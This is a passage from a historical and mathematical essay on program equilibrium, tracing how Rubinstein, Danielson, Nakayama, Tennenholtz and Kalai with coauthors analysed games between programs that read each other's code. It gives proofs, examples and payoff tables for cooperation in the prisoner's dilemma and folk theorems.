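Rubinstein treated the two kinds of rationality in separate sections of his chapter on computability. In one he asks whether a program can always choose the best action, and in the next, section 10.4, he asks which program a player should choose. He begins section 10.4 with possible reasons for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not an algorithm, and it does not determine the moves if both players adopt it. "If I don't cooperate, my opponent will defect"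 requires each player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on the player's own action. But "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" makes sense, because a program can carry it out. Two self-recognising programs are then in equilibrium in the program game, which Rubinstein called the machine game.

He extended this to other two-player games. An outcome $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$ of the base game is *enforceable* if, for each player $i$, the other player $j$ has an action $p_j^*$ such that

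$$u_i(a_i, p_j^*) \le u_i(a_1^*, a_2^*) \quad \text{for every action } a_i.$$

An outcome is enforceable if each player has one fixed punishment that leaves the other no better off than under that outcome, whatever the other does. According to Rubinstein's theorem, every enforceable outcome results from some equilibrium of the machine game.

He left the proof as an exercise. Player $j$'s program plays $a_j^*$ if it reads the expected text from player $i$, and $p_j^*$ otherwise. It only compares texts, so it always halts. A player who submits a program that never halts gets the default action, and the punishment works against that action like any other. If the players have different roles, their programs differ, and each program has to check for the other's text instead of its own. Howard's programs P and Q, whose texts were identical except for a label, already did this.

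Rubinstein's theorem has the same structure as the one Tennenholtz published in 2004, but its assumptions are more restrictive. Rubinstein's players cannot randomise, either when they keep to the agreement or when they punish, whereas Tennenholtz's can in both cases. With Howard's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are enforceable in Rubinstein's sense. His theorem therefore gives the payoffs (2, 2) and (1, 1), which are corners of a region, all of which Tennenholtz's theorem gives.

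In some games, no outcome is enforceable under Rubinstein's version. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. A player can beat any fixed punishment by showing the side that wins against it, so an enforceable agreement would have to let both players win, which is impossible. If the players may toss their coins, each can hold the other to an average of 0, and a payoff of 0 for both is an equilibrium payoff under Tennenholtz's theorem.

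In the notes to the chapter, Rubinstein credited many of its ideas to Binmore and Anderlini. He said his presentation of the self-recognising machine followed Howard, and he also referred readers to McAfee. He named no source for the folk theorem. He did not think the limits of computability were very important for economics, and expected ordinary limits on time, machine size and what players can observe to matter more.

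### Gauthier, Danielson and programs that run each other

Philosophers arrived at similar programs by asking whether it can be rational to keep one's side of a bargain. David Gauthier considered *transparent* people, whose intentions others can see, and advocated *constrained maximisation*, which means cooperating if the other player would cooperate provided that you did, and defecting otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that they are at least "translucent", and that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals.

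Peter Danielson turned such rules into software in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where each agent is a program that other programs can read and run. In Nigel Howard's metagames, a player who announced a conditional rule would often gain by breaking it. Danielson avoids this problem by making the rule itself the player, so a program that imitates its opponent cannot reconsider later.

A program that runs its opponent may also never reach a move. Two programs that each run the other and then do the opposite are likely to fall into the same endless regress as Howard's simulators. Danielson described such pairs as "incoherent". An imitator and a program that does the opposite are also incoherent if written in the straightforward way. Two players who each follow the rule "do the opposite" could consistently play (C, D) or (D, C), but programs that find their moves only by running each other never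 reach either outcome.

Constrained maximisation threatens to run into the same trouble. To decide what to do, one constrained maximiser has to find out how the other would respond to cooperation, and the other has to ask the same about the first. Danielson managed to write an approximation that does cooperate with itself. He preferred another strategy, *reciprocal cooperation*, which cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return for cooperation and would defect in return for defection. He wrote a version of this that cooperates with itself as well. With Howard's payoffs, the results described in the encyclopedia come out as follows, where each row gives the earnings of one of Danielson's programs:

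| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two strategies differ only in how they treat unconditional cooperators, whom the reciprocal cooperator exploits. It does as well as the other strategy against everyone else, so it looks like the better choice for anyone who cares only about payoffs.

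Both programs also cooperate with a program whose text differs from their own, which MIRROR never does. They look at how the opponent would behave, which an extra space does not change. But neither can play against every possible program. The encyclopedia therefore claims only that, if the pairing is coherent, the constrained maximiser seems certain to get at least the payoff for mutual defection. It is also unclear what would count as the best program. In one of Nigel Howard's games, one can compare a rule with every alternative on its level, but Danielson's agents can meet any program, including ones that leave the result undefined. Danielson looked for programs that do well against a good range of opponents and did not prove that any pair of them was in equilibrium. Tennenholtz mentioned his work in 2004.

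### Nakayama's families of programs

Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University in Tokyo, kept Howard's method of comparing program texts but changed what counts as a match. His paper, *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, is dated December 1999 and appeared in a Kyoto mathematical series in 2000. He started from Howard's observation that a self-recognising program defects against programs that differ from it only trivially. The recursion theorem has infinitely many solutions, so there are infinitely many self-recognising programs, and none of them cooperates with any of the others.

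Nakayama showed that a program cannot make its cooperation conditional on the other program behaving as it does, because it cannot always tell whether that condition holds. This follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide in every case whether another program has it. Computing the same function as a given program is such a property.

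He therefore settled for a smaller class that a program can check, using a technique called padding. It starts with a finite list $M$ of instructions that have no effect on what a program does. Adding instructions from $M$ to the end of a program, in any order and as often as one likes, makes new programs that do exactly what the original does. If $M$ contains two instructions, there are two versions with one addition, four with two, and so on. Two programs are *kin*, written $R^*(x, y)$, if one can make both from a common ancestor in this way, and every program counts as its own kin.

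A program can always decide whether two others are kin. It can strip the idle instructions from the ends of both and compare what is left. Nakayama's formal proof is a search for the common ancestor, which must end because the ancestor's Gödel number cannot be larger than that of either descendant. Write $\varphi_x(y)$ for the output of program $x$ when it reads program $y$. A *kinship-recognising program* is a program $x$ with

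$$\varphi_x(y) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } R^*(x, y), \\ D & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This definition is circular, because $x$ appears in the rule $x$ must follow. The existence proof removes the circularity with the recursion theorem, as for MIRROR. Let $h(x, y)$ be C if $x$ and $y$ are kin and D if they aren't. Since kinship is decidable, $h$ is computable. The theorem then gives a program $x$ such that $\varphi_x(y) = h(x, y)$ for every $y$, and this $x$ is a kinship-recogniser. If $M$ is empty, each program is kin only to itself, and the result is Howard's program.

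Any relative of a kinship-recogniser computes the same function and has the same relatives, so it is a kinship-recogniser too, and the whole family cooperates. In Howard's tournament, ten relatives with different padding would have done as well as ten identical MIRRORs. Padding cannot change what a program does, so a relative cannot cheat the way a program that merely contained Howard's shared subroutine could. Two members of a family are in program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another relative gets the same payoff, and if a player switches to an outsider, the other player's program defects.

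This answers part of the fragility objection, four years before Tennenholtz's article. It doesn't quite cover Howard's example, where the extra spaces are inside a line rather than at the end of the program. But the same proof works for any decidable way of sorting programs into families, such as one that ignores spaces wherever they have no effect. Two people who write kinship-recognisers independently still gain nothing, because their programs have no common ancestor and will defect against each other.

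Nakayama also found that every self-recognising program exploits some other program. He called a program *self-sacrificing* if it defects against its own copy but cooperates with some other program. Suppose that $x$ is a self-recognising program and $z$ is a different text that computes the same function. Then $z$ cooperates only with $x$, so it defects against its own copy and is self-sacrificing. But $x$ defects against $z$, because their texts differ. In Nakayama's version of the dilemma, $x$ gets 4 and $z$ gets 0.

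Such a program could easily arise by accident. If someone copied Howard's listing and put an extra space in an instruction but not in its stored copy, the program would still check for the original listing. It would cooperate with the original and get nothing, whereas a program with the extra space in both places would get 1 against the original.

With kinship-recognition, programs no longer meet defection merely because they contain padding, but some other cooperative programs still do. For every kinship-recogniser $x$, there is a program outside its family that computes the same function and cooperates with every member of the family, yet every member defects against it. No wider definition of kinship could include all these programs, because a program can decide which programs belong to its family but not which programs compute the same function.

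For a similar reason, kinship-recognisers from different families cannot agree to cooperate with all other kinship-recognisers. Nakayama proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary opponent is a kinship-recogniser. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. If a program does stop, running it will eventually confirm this, but no procedure can confirm in every case that an opponent is a kinship-recogniser, or in every case that it is not.

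Nakayama argued that impossibility results like Anderlini's also follow from Rice's theorem. No program can tell whether an arbitrary opponent can give the answers C and D, or whether it will always give one of them. Nakayama concluded that the game needs an outside umpire, with powers no program has, to admit only programs that always answer. Howard's time limit was a cruder solution, but organisers could enforce it.

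### Who read Howard's article

The mathematical index MaRDI lists four works that cite Howard. Three are by Anderlini: the 1990 article, the paper on common interest games, and *Forecasting Errors and Bounded Rationality*, which had been a Cambridge discussion paper in 1988. The fourth is *Effective Choice in the Single-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, which the index does not date. Rubinstein's textbook and Nakayama's paper also cite Howard but are missing from the index, so the known total is six, at least five of them from before 2004. Anderlini and Rubinstein also cited McAfee, but Nakayama did not.

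It is uncertain whether Canning knew either work. His article is not in the index, but given these gaps, that is weak evidence that he didn't. He had written about players as Turing machines in a 1988 London School of Economics discussion paper. Howard and Binmore were both at the school then, so he had a good chance of hearing about the idea.

Few people read Howard's article, but the idea was not forgotten. By 1998 a short chapter in an MIT Press textbook covered the self-recognising program, the cooperative equilibrium and a folk theorem, with references to both Howard and McAfee. Howard's readers were nearly all economists interested in computability, and several were more interested in what programs cannot do. Philosophers discussed similar ideas separately. In 2003 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of transparent players drew on Nigel Howard, Gauthier and Danielson,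 and did not mention J. V. Howard or McAfee.

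## 2004: Tennenholtz names program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist from the Technion in Israel, wrote *Program Equilibrium* while he was with Stanford University's computer science department. The article appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in November 2004. Economists who had already written about programs that read each other had mostly studied how the limits of computation affect rational players, whereas Tennenholtz started from the fact that some real players were already programs.

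Tennenholtz's best-known example was eBay, where users could leave simple programs to bid on their behalf. Economists had extended their theories to the Internet in other ways, for instance by taking account of the network that connects the bidders. In most of that work it made little difference that programs did the bidding instead of people, but Tennenholtz wanted a result that depended on the use of programs.

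Tennenholtz described two programmers who share a computer. Each submits a program that decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each programmer would rather both open their space than neither, but would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which opening the space is cooperation.

### Instructions and files

Tennenholtz credited his main idea to John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a 1945 design for an electronic computer. As he read it, the report describes a program as both a set of instructions and a file that the program itself or other programs can read and compare. A self-recognising program depends on both roles, because it carries out an instruction to compare two files, one of which contains that instruction. Tennenholtz also remarked that von Neumann had these ideas at about the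 same time he and Morgenstern were founding game theory, though Nash equilibrium came only in the 1950s.

This is a rather modern reading of the report. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, point out that the word "program" never appears in it. Von Neumann proposed keeping instructions and data in one memory mainly to simplify the machine. He also wanted each word of memory marked as an instruction or data, and an operation that wrote to an instruction could change only the address in it. Programs that compare each other's texts came later. McAfee and J. V. Howard had taken the same idea from mathematical logic.

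### A language without loops

To define a game of choosing programs, one has to say which programs there are. Tennenholtz did this with a formal grammar, which generates all the allowed texts. Its main elements are:

- `DO`, followed by a list of probabilities, which makes the player's move and ends the program. In the prisoner's dilemma, `DO(1,0)` cooperates for certain and `DO(0,1)` defects for certain.
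- Variables such as `X(1,2)`, which can store such a list.
- `IF`, `THEN` and `ELSE`, with conditions that test whether two things are equal or different.
- `P1`, `P2` and so on, which stand for the texts of the players' programs, and `MY PROGRAM`, which stands for the text of the program that contains it.
- `MY INDEX`, which stands for the number of the player who submitted the program.

Since the language has no loops, every program halts. A program must also reach a `DO` on every branch, and any variable it uses there must have a value. A computer can easily check this before the game. Nakayama had allowed arbitrary programs, and concluded that only an umpire with powers beyond any program could keep out those that never answer. Tennenholtz's language is limited enough that an ordinary program can be the umpire. Anyone who submits a faulty text gets a very low payoff, so nobody has a reason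 to submit one.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennenholtz's first theorem states that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Both submit this program:

> `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP;`

For the proof, let $a$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation and $d$ the payoff for mutual defection. A player who cooperates alone gets $b$, and one who defects alone gets $c$, with $c > a > d > b$. If both players submit the program, the texts are equal and each gets $a$. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets $b$, $d$, or an average of the two, all of which are less than $a$.

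This program is J. V. Howard's MIRROR in one line instead of 37. Tennenholtz's computer gives every program its own text and its opponent's, so a program doesn't have to quine to get its own text, and this one doesn't use `MY PROGRAM` at all.

The players also have to be bound by what their programs decide, because a player who saw that both programs had chosen cooperation could otherwise defect and get 3. Tennenholtz noted that the computer works out the players' strategies but need not be the authority that carries them out. If it isn't, something else has to enforce them. In the disk space example, the computer can open the space itself.

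### The punishing program

The second theorem covers every game with finitely many players and moves. Let $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$ be an agreed set of strategies, one for each of $n$ players, who may randomise independently. If

$$u_i(f) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

where $v_i$ is player $i$'s minimax payoff, then there is a program equilibrium in which the players play $f$.

For the proof, choose strategies with which the other players can hold player $i$ to $v_i$, and write $m_{ij}$ for player $j$'s part in this punishment. All players submit one program, which works as follows:

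1. It stores each punishment $m_{ij}$ in the variable `X(i,j)`. This takes $n(n-1)$ assignments.
2. It stores each agreed strategy $f_i$ in `X(i,i)`, which takes another $n$.
3. It goes through the players in order, skipping its own. If it finds that player $i$'s text differs from `MY PROGRAM`, it plays the strategy in `X(i, MY INDEX)`, its own part in punishing player $i$, and stops.
4. If it finds no difference, it plays `X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX)`, which is its own part of the agreement.

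With three players, the program stores nine strategies, and each player's copy checks the other two players' texts. The copies are identical but can act differently because `MY INDEX` has a different value for each player. Rubinstein's players needed different programs for different roles.

In Tennenholtz's proof, if everyone submits this program, no program finds a mismatch and the players carry out the agreement. If player $i$ alone submits another text, every other player's program reaches step 3 and plays its part in the punishment. Player $i$ then gets at most $v_i$, which is no more than the agreement gives. If two players deviate together, the others punish only the one with the lower number, since their programs stop at the first mismatch. This doesn't affect the proof, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one player's deviation at a time.

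### A case with unequal payoffs

Suppose that Row and Column, playing the dilemma with J. V. Howard's payoffs, agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will cooperate with probability 3/4. Row is player 1 and Column is player 2. The program stores four strategies:

| | For Row to play | For Column to play |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed strategy** | `X(1,1)` = (1, 0) | `X(2,2)` = (3/4, 1/4) |
| **If the other player's text differs** | `X(2,1)` = (0, 1) | `X(1,2)` = (0, 1) |

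Row's copy skips the check on player 1, finds that Column's text matches its own, and cooperates. Column's copy checks Row's text, skips the check on player 2, and cooperates with probability 3/4. Putting $p = 1$ and $q = 3/4$ into the payoff formulas gives

$$u_{\text{Row}} = 1 - 1 + 2 \cdot \tfrac34 = 1.5, \qquad u_{\text{Column}} = 1 - \tfrac34 + 2 = 2.25.$$

Both payoffs are above the minimax payoff of 1. If either player submits another program, the other player's copy defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Row accepts the worse side of an unequal bargain because deviating would lose it another half a unit.

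If Column changed only the 3/4 to 1/2 and Row still cooperated, Column's payoff would rise to 2.5. But the probability is part of the text, so the two programs would no longer match. Both would defect, and Column would get only 1. In a repeated game, players who see only each other's moves would need many rounds to distinguish a player who cooperates three quarters of the time from one who cooperates half the time. Here, the programs detect the change by comparing their texts before either player moves.

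Computers can't store every probability exactly. Tennenholtz noted that a machine with $k$ binary digits can represent a probability to within $2^{-k}$. Two digits are enough for 3/4, but no finite number of digits gives exactly 1/3, so programs can reach some payoffs only approximately.

### Why equilibria pay at least the minimax payoff

With the punishing program, players can reach every payoff that is feasible by independent mixing and individually rational. Tennenholtz also stated that these are the only program equilibrium payoffs, but his proof doesn't cover that half of the theorem. Program equilibrium payoffs are feasible because the programs output independent mixed strategies. It remains to show that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff.

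In Tennenholtz's language, player $i$ can easily find a program that earns at least $v_i$ against the other players' programs. Those programs can test only whether texts are equal, so they react in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. Player $i$ can find the best reply to that fixed reaction and submit a program that always plays it, adding a few idle semicolons if the text happens to match another player's. Player $i$ therefore earns at least $v_i$ in any program equilibrium.

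Tennenholtz wrote that his simplified language involved no loss of generality. That is true of the equilibria he constructed, but with three or more players the other half of the theorem can fail in a richer language. Suppose a thief picks one of two doors and two guards each pick a door to watch. Stopping the thief takes both guards, so the thief gets 0 if both are at the chosen door and 1 otherwise. If the guards choose independently, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin. Both are then at the thief's door a quarter of the time, so the thief's minimax payoff is 3/4.

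If the guards' programs can work out how likely the thief's program is to choose each door, they can both go to the likelier one. The thief's best plan is then to choose each door half the time, which earns 1/2, less than the minimax payoff. This can't happen with only two players if they may randomise, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem a player can secure the minimax payoff even after revealing the probability of each move.

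### One exact text

To cooperate, the players must submit the same text down to the last character. The final `STOP` in the prisoner's dilemma program has no effect, because a program always stops after a `DO`. Tennenholtz included it only for clarity. But if one player leaves it out, the texts differ and both players defect, as they would over the extra spaces in J. V. Howard's listing.

No equilibrium of Tennenholtz's two-player games avoids this problem. A program can test only whether its opponent's text is the same as its own. If the texts differ, either player can switch to a program that makes any other move, and the opponent's move stays the same as long as the new text doesn't match the opponent's. In equilibrium neither player gains by switching, so their moves must already form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Two different programs therefore never cooperate in an equilibrium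 of the prisoner's dilemma. Howard's programs P and Q, which recognise each other but not themselves, can't be written in this language. Neither can Nakayama's kinship-recognisers, which have to strip idle instructions from a text before comparing it.

A mismatch can leave both players worse off than if they had never used programs. Suppose the two friends who want to meet at a café both use the punishing program, but one of them lists the assignments in a different order. Each program treats the other as a deviation and punishes it by choosing its own player's favourite café with probability 2/3. The friends meet only four times in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average. If they had agreed on a café, even the one who liked it less would have got 1.

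The players also have to agree on the payoffs, because the program text includes the agreed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row prefers the program that gives both players 2, while Column prefers the one that gives Row 1.5 and Column 2.25. Either program is an equilibrium if both submit it, but if they submit different ones, both defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) called the equilibrium between exact copies "fragile" and thought it unlikely to occur in practice.

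### Separate coin tosses

The programs in Tennenholtz's model output probabilities, and the random draws that follow are independent. This rules out no payoffs in the dilemma with J. V. Howard's numbers, but it does in some other prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3. With one toss of a shared coin, the players could decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, and each would get 2.5 on average. If each cooperates independently with probability $p$, each gets

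$$2p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - 2p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 3/4$, where it equals 2.125. The players can't get a higher equal payoff by using different probabilities, because in this game the one who cooperates less always gets more.

Tennenholtz wrote in a note that he did not use mixtures of programs, and suggested them for further study. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues agreed that program equilibria improve on a game's ordinary Nash equilibria but objected that they "fail to reach full efficiency".

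### The Howard in the footnote

Tennenholtz's manuscript has sixteen references. Most concern software agents, folk theorems, or players with limited memory or communication, and two are works by von Neumann. The manuscript does not cite McAfee, J. V. Howard, Binmore or Anderlini. The only work by Rubinstein it cites is a 1986 article on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it does not cite the textbook with his folk theorem for programs that read each other.

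The name Howard does appear once, in the closing discussion, where Tennenholtz wrote that program equilibrium offers a rigorous way to implement conditional moves, "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson". He gave no initials or dates, and neither man is in the reference list. A footnote links to the transparency section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma. A reader who knows J. V. Howard's article could easily take the mention of Howard for an acknowledgement of it, since the article is about the prisoner's dilemma and contains Tennenholtz's main example.

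But the Howard Tennenholtz meant was almost certainly Nigel Howard, who invented metagames. The section on transparency in the 2003 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nigel Howard as probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically, then turns to Danielson. It does not mention J. V. Howard. The 1999 and 2001 versions contain the same passage, so it hardly matters which one Tennenholtz read. His wording also fits the section, whose first sentence introduces transparency as a way to bring "conditional moves" into the dilemma.

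Tennenholtz could have added references before publication, but the MaRDI index shows no sign that he did. It lists twelve references for the published article, ten of them with titles, and all ten are also in the manuscript. The other two are probably books from the manuscript's list, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Neither is likely to be J. V. Howard's article, because the index has a titled entry for that article and does not list *Program Equilibrium* among the four works citing it.

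Tennenholtz discussed several lines of research whose similarity to his own he called mostly superficial, so he had little reason to leave out an article that contained the same program. The simplest explanation is that he didn't know the article, though none of this proves that he had never heard of J. V. Howard or McAfee.

Tennenholtz did have access to an account of programs that read each other, because the encyclopedia's section on transparency describes Danielson's agents. His own programs compare texts without running them, so they avoid the endless loops that Danielson's can fall into. The footnote doesn't show whether he read about Danielson before he had his own idea or only when looking for related work.

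### What Tennenholtz added

Tennenholtz's first theorem was a rediscovery. McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described the program it uses, and Rubinstein had shown that two copies of that program are in Nash equilibrium.

The second theorem is more general than Rubinstein's folk theorem because it covers any number of players and lets them randomise. Tennenholtz also gave the first general definition of equilibrium between programs that read each other, for any finite game and a fully specified language. Rubinstein had needed only the ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium for his two machines.

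Tennenholtz also gave the idea a name that other researchers adopted. MaRDI lists twenty works that cite his article and four that cite Howard's. Some later authors started from Tennenholtz and found Howard only afterwards. In a 2010 version of *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, the computer scientists Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge wrote that Tennenholtz had introduced the concept. In the published article (2013), they credited Howard with introducing it and wrote that Tennenholtz had formalised it further. This is fairer to Howard but credits him with slightly too much, since he never defined an equilibrium in the choice of programs.

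## 2007 to 2010: Kalai and coauthors on commitment, Fortnow on running time

Tennenholtz left open what happens when players choose among programs at random. Ehud Kalai of Northwestern University, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet presented a paper called "Meta-Games and Program Equilibrium" at two conferences in 2004. They rewrote it as the 2007 draft on voluntary commitments, then published it in 2010 as *A commitment folk theorem*. The 2010 paper proved that two players who choose at random can get any individually rational payoffs that a shared coin would give them. By then, Kalai and his coauthors had replaced the programs with something more abstract. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist at Northwestern, instead let players submit any program they liked, but reduced their payoffs the longer it ran.

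### Promises that respond to promises

Economists had written about commitment since the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling observed that a player can gain by giving up the freedom to choose later, for instance by sending an agent with instructions that nobody can change. Kalai and colleagues studied conditional commitments, such as a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. If every seller in a market makes that promise, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each of them.

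Some conditional promises are impossible to keep. Suppose two shops both advertise that they sell an item for 500 dollars and will undercut any competitor's price by 50. Each price would have to be 50 dollars lower than the other. Nigel Howard had avoided such contradictions with his endless series of levels, but Kalai and colleagues suspected that the series was too complex to be of much use. They used a single level, in which a promise may depend on what the other player has promised but not on the move that results from it.

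The shops can satisfy this if each advertisement consists of a posted price $p$ and a rule $h$ for responding to the other shop's posted price. Shop 1 then sells at $h_1(p_2)$ and shop 2 at $h_2(p_1)$. If both post 500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by 50, both sell at 450 and both keep their promises.

In the general model, each player $i$ chooses a *commitment device* $d_i$ from a set $D_i$. Every device has a *response function* $r_{d_i}$, which assigns a move in the base game to each device the opponent might choose. If the players choose $d_1$ and $d_2$, their moves are

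$$R(d_1, d_2) = \big(r_{d_1}(d_2),\, r_{d_2}(d_1)\big).$$

The sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ and the function $R$ make up a *device space*, and the game of choosing devices is the *commitment game*. It is a program game in which a table of responses replaces the programs. The table can be any that gives one pair of moves for each pair of devices. It doesn't have to include every possible response function, so Wärneryd's proof that players can't choose from all possible rules does not rule out such a table.

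The table also leaves out the hardest part of writing such programs, which is making sure they don't simulate each other forever. Two programs that do so never produce moves to enter in the table, so whoever sets up the device space must exclude such pairs. In the pricing example, Kalai and colleagues gave this job to the newspaper, which checks that the advertisements lead to definite prices.

### The option of not committing

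One could make players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by offering each of them a single device that cooperates, but this would just take away their choice. Kalai and colleagues therefore wanted device spaces to be *voluntary*, which means that players can still play the base game as if there were no devices. For every move $s_i$ in the base game, player $i$ must have a neutral device with two properties:

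- It plays $s_i$ whatever device the opponent has chosen.
- The opponent's devices respond to it exactly as they respond to player $i$'s other neutral devices.

An opponent's device can therefore react to the fact that a player hasn't committed, but not to the move that the player has chosen.

This privacy also means that no equilibrium of a voluntary commitment game can give a player less than the minimax payoff. A player can choose among the neutral devices with the mixed strategy that secures that payoff, and the opponent's device can't react to the result.

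Kalai and colleagues illustrated the model with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. They can act for themselves or hire a lawyer, who may be flexible or tough. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the commitment game looks like this:

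| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperates alone | Defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperates alone** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defects alone** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is a weakly dominant strategy because it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other spouse does, and strictly better if the other spouse also hires one. It is also an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, but neither has a reason to prefer a tough lawyer.

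No program has this advantage in an ordinary program game. Only MIRROR itself gets 2 against MIRROR, and only an exact copy of a MIRROR with an extra space gets 2 against that version, so no program is a best reply to both. The divorce example is simpler because it has just one kind of flexible lawyer.

### Two random numbers in place of a coin

Suppose again that defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3:

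| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A shared coin between (C, D) and (D, C) gives each player 2.5, compared with at most 2.125 from independent mixing with equal probabilities.

A coin also lets the players reach additional unequal payoffs. Their payoffs add up to at most 5, and only when exactly one of them cooperates. With independent mixing, they can ensure this only if one always cooperates and the other always defects. The cooperator then gets 0, which is less than the minimax payoff of 1, so Tennenholtz's theorem gives none of the payoff pairs that add up to 5. With a coin, which may be biased, the players can get every such pair from (4, 1) to (1, 4).

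Kalai and colleagues showed that the players can do without the coin if each chooses a device at random. A device in their construction has three parts: a plan, a number and a fall-back move. In a simple version for this game, the number is 0 or 1, and both players submit the following plan: "If our numbers are equal, Row cooperates and Column defects. If they differ, Row defects and Column cooperates." The fall-back move is D. As long as both devices contain this plan, the payoffs are:

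| | Column's number is 0 | Column's number is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's number is 0** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Row's number is 1** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

If Column picks each number half the time, Row gets 2.5 on average with either number. The same is true for Column if Row picks at random. If Row submits a device with a different plan, or with none, Column's device plays its fall-back move, which is to defect. Row then gets at most 1, so neither player gains by deviating.

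Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*. Neither player has to trust the other to choose fairly, because the result is fair as long as one of them does. But if Row always picked 0, Column could also pick 0 and get 5 every time.

The full construction works the same way for any probabilities. The numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the devices add them and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either player chooses uniformly, the result is uniform whatever the other player chose. The plan divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each pair of moves, and each piece is as long as the probability of its pair.

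The lottery works only if the players can't back out after the draw. The player who has to cooperate gets 0, but would get 1 by defecting. Each player's average payoff is above the minimax payoff, but one player always ends up below it.

A coin without conditional punishment wouldn't help either. Robert Aumann had studied random private signals that players receive before they move, and these can improve on Nash equilibrium in some games. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player signaled to cooperate still does better by defecting, because defecting doesn't change the opponent's move. In the commitment game, submitting a different device does change it.

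Cooper and colleagues later gave all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which is similar to the shared coin. They proved that programs that simulate each other can then reach any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than their minimax payoff.

### What an opponent must not see

Choosing a fall-back move is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the right punishment whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, a punisher has to show heads or tails at random. The devices of Kalai and colleagues can't randomize, so the player has to toss a coin beforehand and store the result as the fall-back move. But an opponent's device that could read the stored result would show whichever side beats it.

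Kalai and colleagues solved this by excluding such devices from the space. A device can react to another's plan and number, but never to its fall-back move. This is easy to arrange in a table of responses but harder with programs that can read every character of each other's text. Kalai and colleagues also mentioned another possible solution, in which a device punishes any opponent whose device reacts to its fall-back move.

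For written contracts, they described a way to hide the random numbers. Suppose two people have to decide who gets an item they can't divide. Each writes a large number in the contract that is the product of either two or three primes. The person who made the number knows how many prime factors it has, but in practice nobody else can work this out. After both sign, they reveal the factors. If both numbers have the same number of prime factors, the first person gets the item. Otherwise, the second person does.

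### The commitment folk theorem

By the theorem, every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space in which players can reach any payoff pair that is individually rational and feasible with correlated play. The commitment game with that one device space has a Nash equilibrium for each of these pairs. In the 2007 draft, Kalai and colleagues pointed out that whoever sets up the device space needs to know only the moves in the base game, not how much the players value the results.

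In the proof, both players submit the plan for the agreed lottery, choose their numbers uniformly, and draw their fall-back moves from their minimax strategies against each other. Changing the number does not affect a player's average payoff. A player who changes the plan faces the opponent's minimax strategy and gets at most the minimax payoff.

This construction uses infinitely many devices. With finitely many, players can get every lottery whose probabilities are multiples of $1/n$, for any $n$ fixed in advance. Kalai and colleagues proved that, if the game's payoffs are rational numbers, finitely many devices can produce all the feasible and individually rational payoffs exactly only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the dilemma with a payoff of 5, they form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), so no finite device space gives them all.

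The same technique works with more players, who can also use it to coordinate a punishment. In the game with two doors, the guards could use a joint lottery to pick one door and both go there, which would lower the thief's payoff from 3/4 to 1/2.

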